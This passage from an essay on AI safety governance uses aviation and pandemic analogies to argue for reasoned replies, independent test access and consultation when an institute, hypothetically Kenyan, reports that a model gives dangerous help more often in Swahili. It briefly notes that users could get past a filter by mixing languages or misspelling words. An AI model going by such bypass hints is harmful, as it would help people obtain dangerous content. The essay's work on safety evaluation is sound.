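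American transport law contains part of this rule. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each one in writing within 90 days. The Secretary may accept all, part or none of it, but must give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply. DOT (2026), an order of the Department of Transportation, shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

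An AI version would add a statement of what evidence would change the answer, and would require a separate reply to each claim. The developer might tell the Kenyan institute:

| Claim | Developer's reply | What would change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives dangerous help more often in Swahili | Accepted, after repeating the test | A repeat test that finds no difference |
| An untrained person could use the answers | Doubted, because an automated grader rated nearly all of them as too vague | Two Swahili-speaking toxicologists judge at least five answers usable |
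| A filter would fix the problem | Doubted, because it might block ordinary medical questions | A trial in which it stops 95% of dangerous requests and blocks under 1% of ordinary ones |

Because the developer gave a reason, the institute in Nairobi can dispute it. The institute could point out that automated graders are unreliable in Swahili. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) notes that in the network's 2025 test of AI agents, automated graders disagreed with human judges most in Swahili, Telugu and Hindi. If the developer had just thanked the institute for its interest, the institute would not have known that the dispute was about the grader.

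Giving reasons also shows when a test was too small. Suppose the developer had tried only ten Swahili requests and its grader recognised half of the dangerous answers. If the true failure rate were 15%, the developer would still have a 46% chance of seeing no failures (0.925¹⁰). Treating the absence of failures as a rebuttal would repeat the mistake some people made with the first British hospital figures on Omicron.

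A popular AI company could not write a reasoned reply to every complaint. NASA received 8,846 aviation reports in February 2026 and issued 36 alerts. European aviation authorities complained that processing reports left them little time to analyse them. The duty to give reasons would therefore have to be limited, and it could apply to reports that include requests someone else can rerun, along with the answers received. This test is fairer than the obvious limit of owing reasons only to recognised institutions, which would exclude the rural clinic that may see a problem first. A nurse in Lilongwe could meet the test without the developer having to judge her credentials.

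Leaving people without an answer also does harm. In aviation, the Commission found that a lack of feedback made people less motivated to report, and 23 of 25 representatives at the European industry workshop said it was unclear what happened to reports after they reached the authorities. AI companies can't rely on automatic monitoring instead. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors.

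The midair collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025 shows that a duty to reply can achieve little. An army helicopter and an airliner collided, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) explains that the FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters there and had not acted on concerns from local air traffic controllers. A local working group had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

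The 90-day law covers recommendations from the NTSB, not from controllers, so it gave the controllers no right to a reasoned reply. But the FAA had also failed to carry out earlier NTSB recommendations, which the law did cover. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists this failure among the factors that contributed to the crash.

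Replies can also be evasive. The Air Current reported that when the NTSB questioned how many planes land at the airport each hour, the FAA answered that it was evaluating the number and would decide on any change after an analysis in 2027. A developer could likewise tell the Kenyan institute that it was evaluating the filter, then change nothing for a year. If it had to give a date and name the evidence it was waiting for, the delay would at least be easier to criticise.

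### Money and access for independent tests

Governments immediately accepted South Africa's report of a new variant because any competent laboratory could check the genomes. But some people seemed to accept South Africa's evidence on the variant's severity only after British scientists found the same thing. The fourth rule would help institutes in more countries produce strong evidence and check others' claims.

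It is unclear whether Kenya has this capacity for AI. In the network's 2025 multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages and Kenya assessed the Swahili answers. In the exercise on AI agents later that year, Kenya's institute designed new tests for fraud, phishing and impersonation. Adan and colleagues found no public record of Kenya running a model itself in either exercise. They found none for Canada either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain who ran the tests. The records also don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models or had agreed to specialise in other work.

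Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects. Only two were highly independent, and both controlled their own resources as well as their test design. Teams that designed a test but depended on others for computing or model access were at best partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern results partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

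They recommend that each institute in a joint exercise get direct access to the models for several years, with the right to publish separately and to keep using the tools it helped to build. The Kenyan institute could then repeat its 400 requests whenever the developer updated the model. It could also test the filter itself instead of taking the developer's word that the problem was fixed.

Such work need not be expensive, although testing the most capable AI agents costs much more. One South African team in the review tested language models without outside funding, using volunteers, its university's hardware and some paid cloud services. A study of AI for reading fetal scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card. African hospitals supplied the scans, but no African institution designed the study or analysed the results. For tests of this size, trained staff and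 control over the work may be scarcer than computing power.

Security is the most serious objection. Each institute with deep access to a powerful model is another place where someone could steal it or learn how to misuse it. However, the Swahili test needs only ordinary user access and a promise that the developer will not close the account over requests about poison. Institutes that need to study a model's inner workings could do so on the developer's own computers, under supervision. It is harder to decide whether institutes should get models before release. None of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues reviewed had that access, so their findings came too late to influence the decision to release.

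Money can also create dependence. An institute that relies on free credits from a developer may hesitate to embarrass that developer. A fund that several governments pay into would reduce this pressure, but the governments might prefer tests that don't embarrass their own companies.

More testing can also create false confidence. Kenya's tests of AI agents covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* warns that readers might wrongly take these tests as a check of Swahili safety in general, when they did not cover other dangers, such as users tricking a model into giving harmful content. An institute that publishes test results should also list what it did not test.

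### A say in the response

The fifth rule would give those who report a danger a chance to influence the response before others decide on it. South African scientists advised against travel bans but had no part in the decision to impose them. During the West African Ebola epidemic, an anthropologist settled a dispute over a burial in Guinea by asking village elders for advice.

The Kenyan institute could help in ways the developer might not anticipate. The Swahili word *dawa* means medicine, but it also appears in everyday terms for insecticide and rat poison, so a crude filter might block a parent who asks about a child's medicine. The institute could give the developer ordinary questions from clinics for testing the filter, and explain what the clinics would lose if the developer withdrew the model.

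But reporters have their own interests. The institute may underrate the danger because Kenya wants to keep a useful service. If the rule were carelessly written, a developer that reported its own fault would help choose its own punishment. People might also report weak findings just to take part in the decisions that follow.

These are good reasons to consult reporters without letting them make the decision. Under the IHR, the WHO's Director-General must consult the affected state about declaring an emergency but can go ahead if they do not agree within 48 hours. An AI regulator could set a similar deadline and consult reporters only after someone had rerun their test. It could ask a developer which fixes are possible but exclude the developer from decisions about fines. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a related lesson from aviation, which separates airlines, regulators and accident investigators.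 It warns that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

Consultation is possible even when the matter is urgent and secret. The American government reportedly worked closely with AI companies on what to disclose about weaknesses in encryption. Those companies had knowledge the government needed and were easy to reach. A Kenyan institute has much less bargaining power, so it would need a rule requiring consultation.

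The institute's advice could be wrong even if it is heard. Users might get around the filter by mixing Swahili with English or misspelling a few words. The institute also does not speak for Tanzanians or Ugandans, who use the same language and might prefer a temporary withdrawal. A regulator would have to decide how many of the people affected to consult and how long to wait for them.

The developer could also accept the finding and its severity, listen carefully to the advice, and withdraw the model anyway because one lawsuit might cost more than the model earns in Kenya. The institute would have suffered no credibility deficit, since the developer believed what the evidence supported, but Kenyan clinics would still have lost the model.
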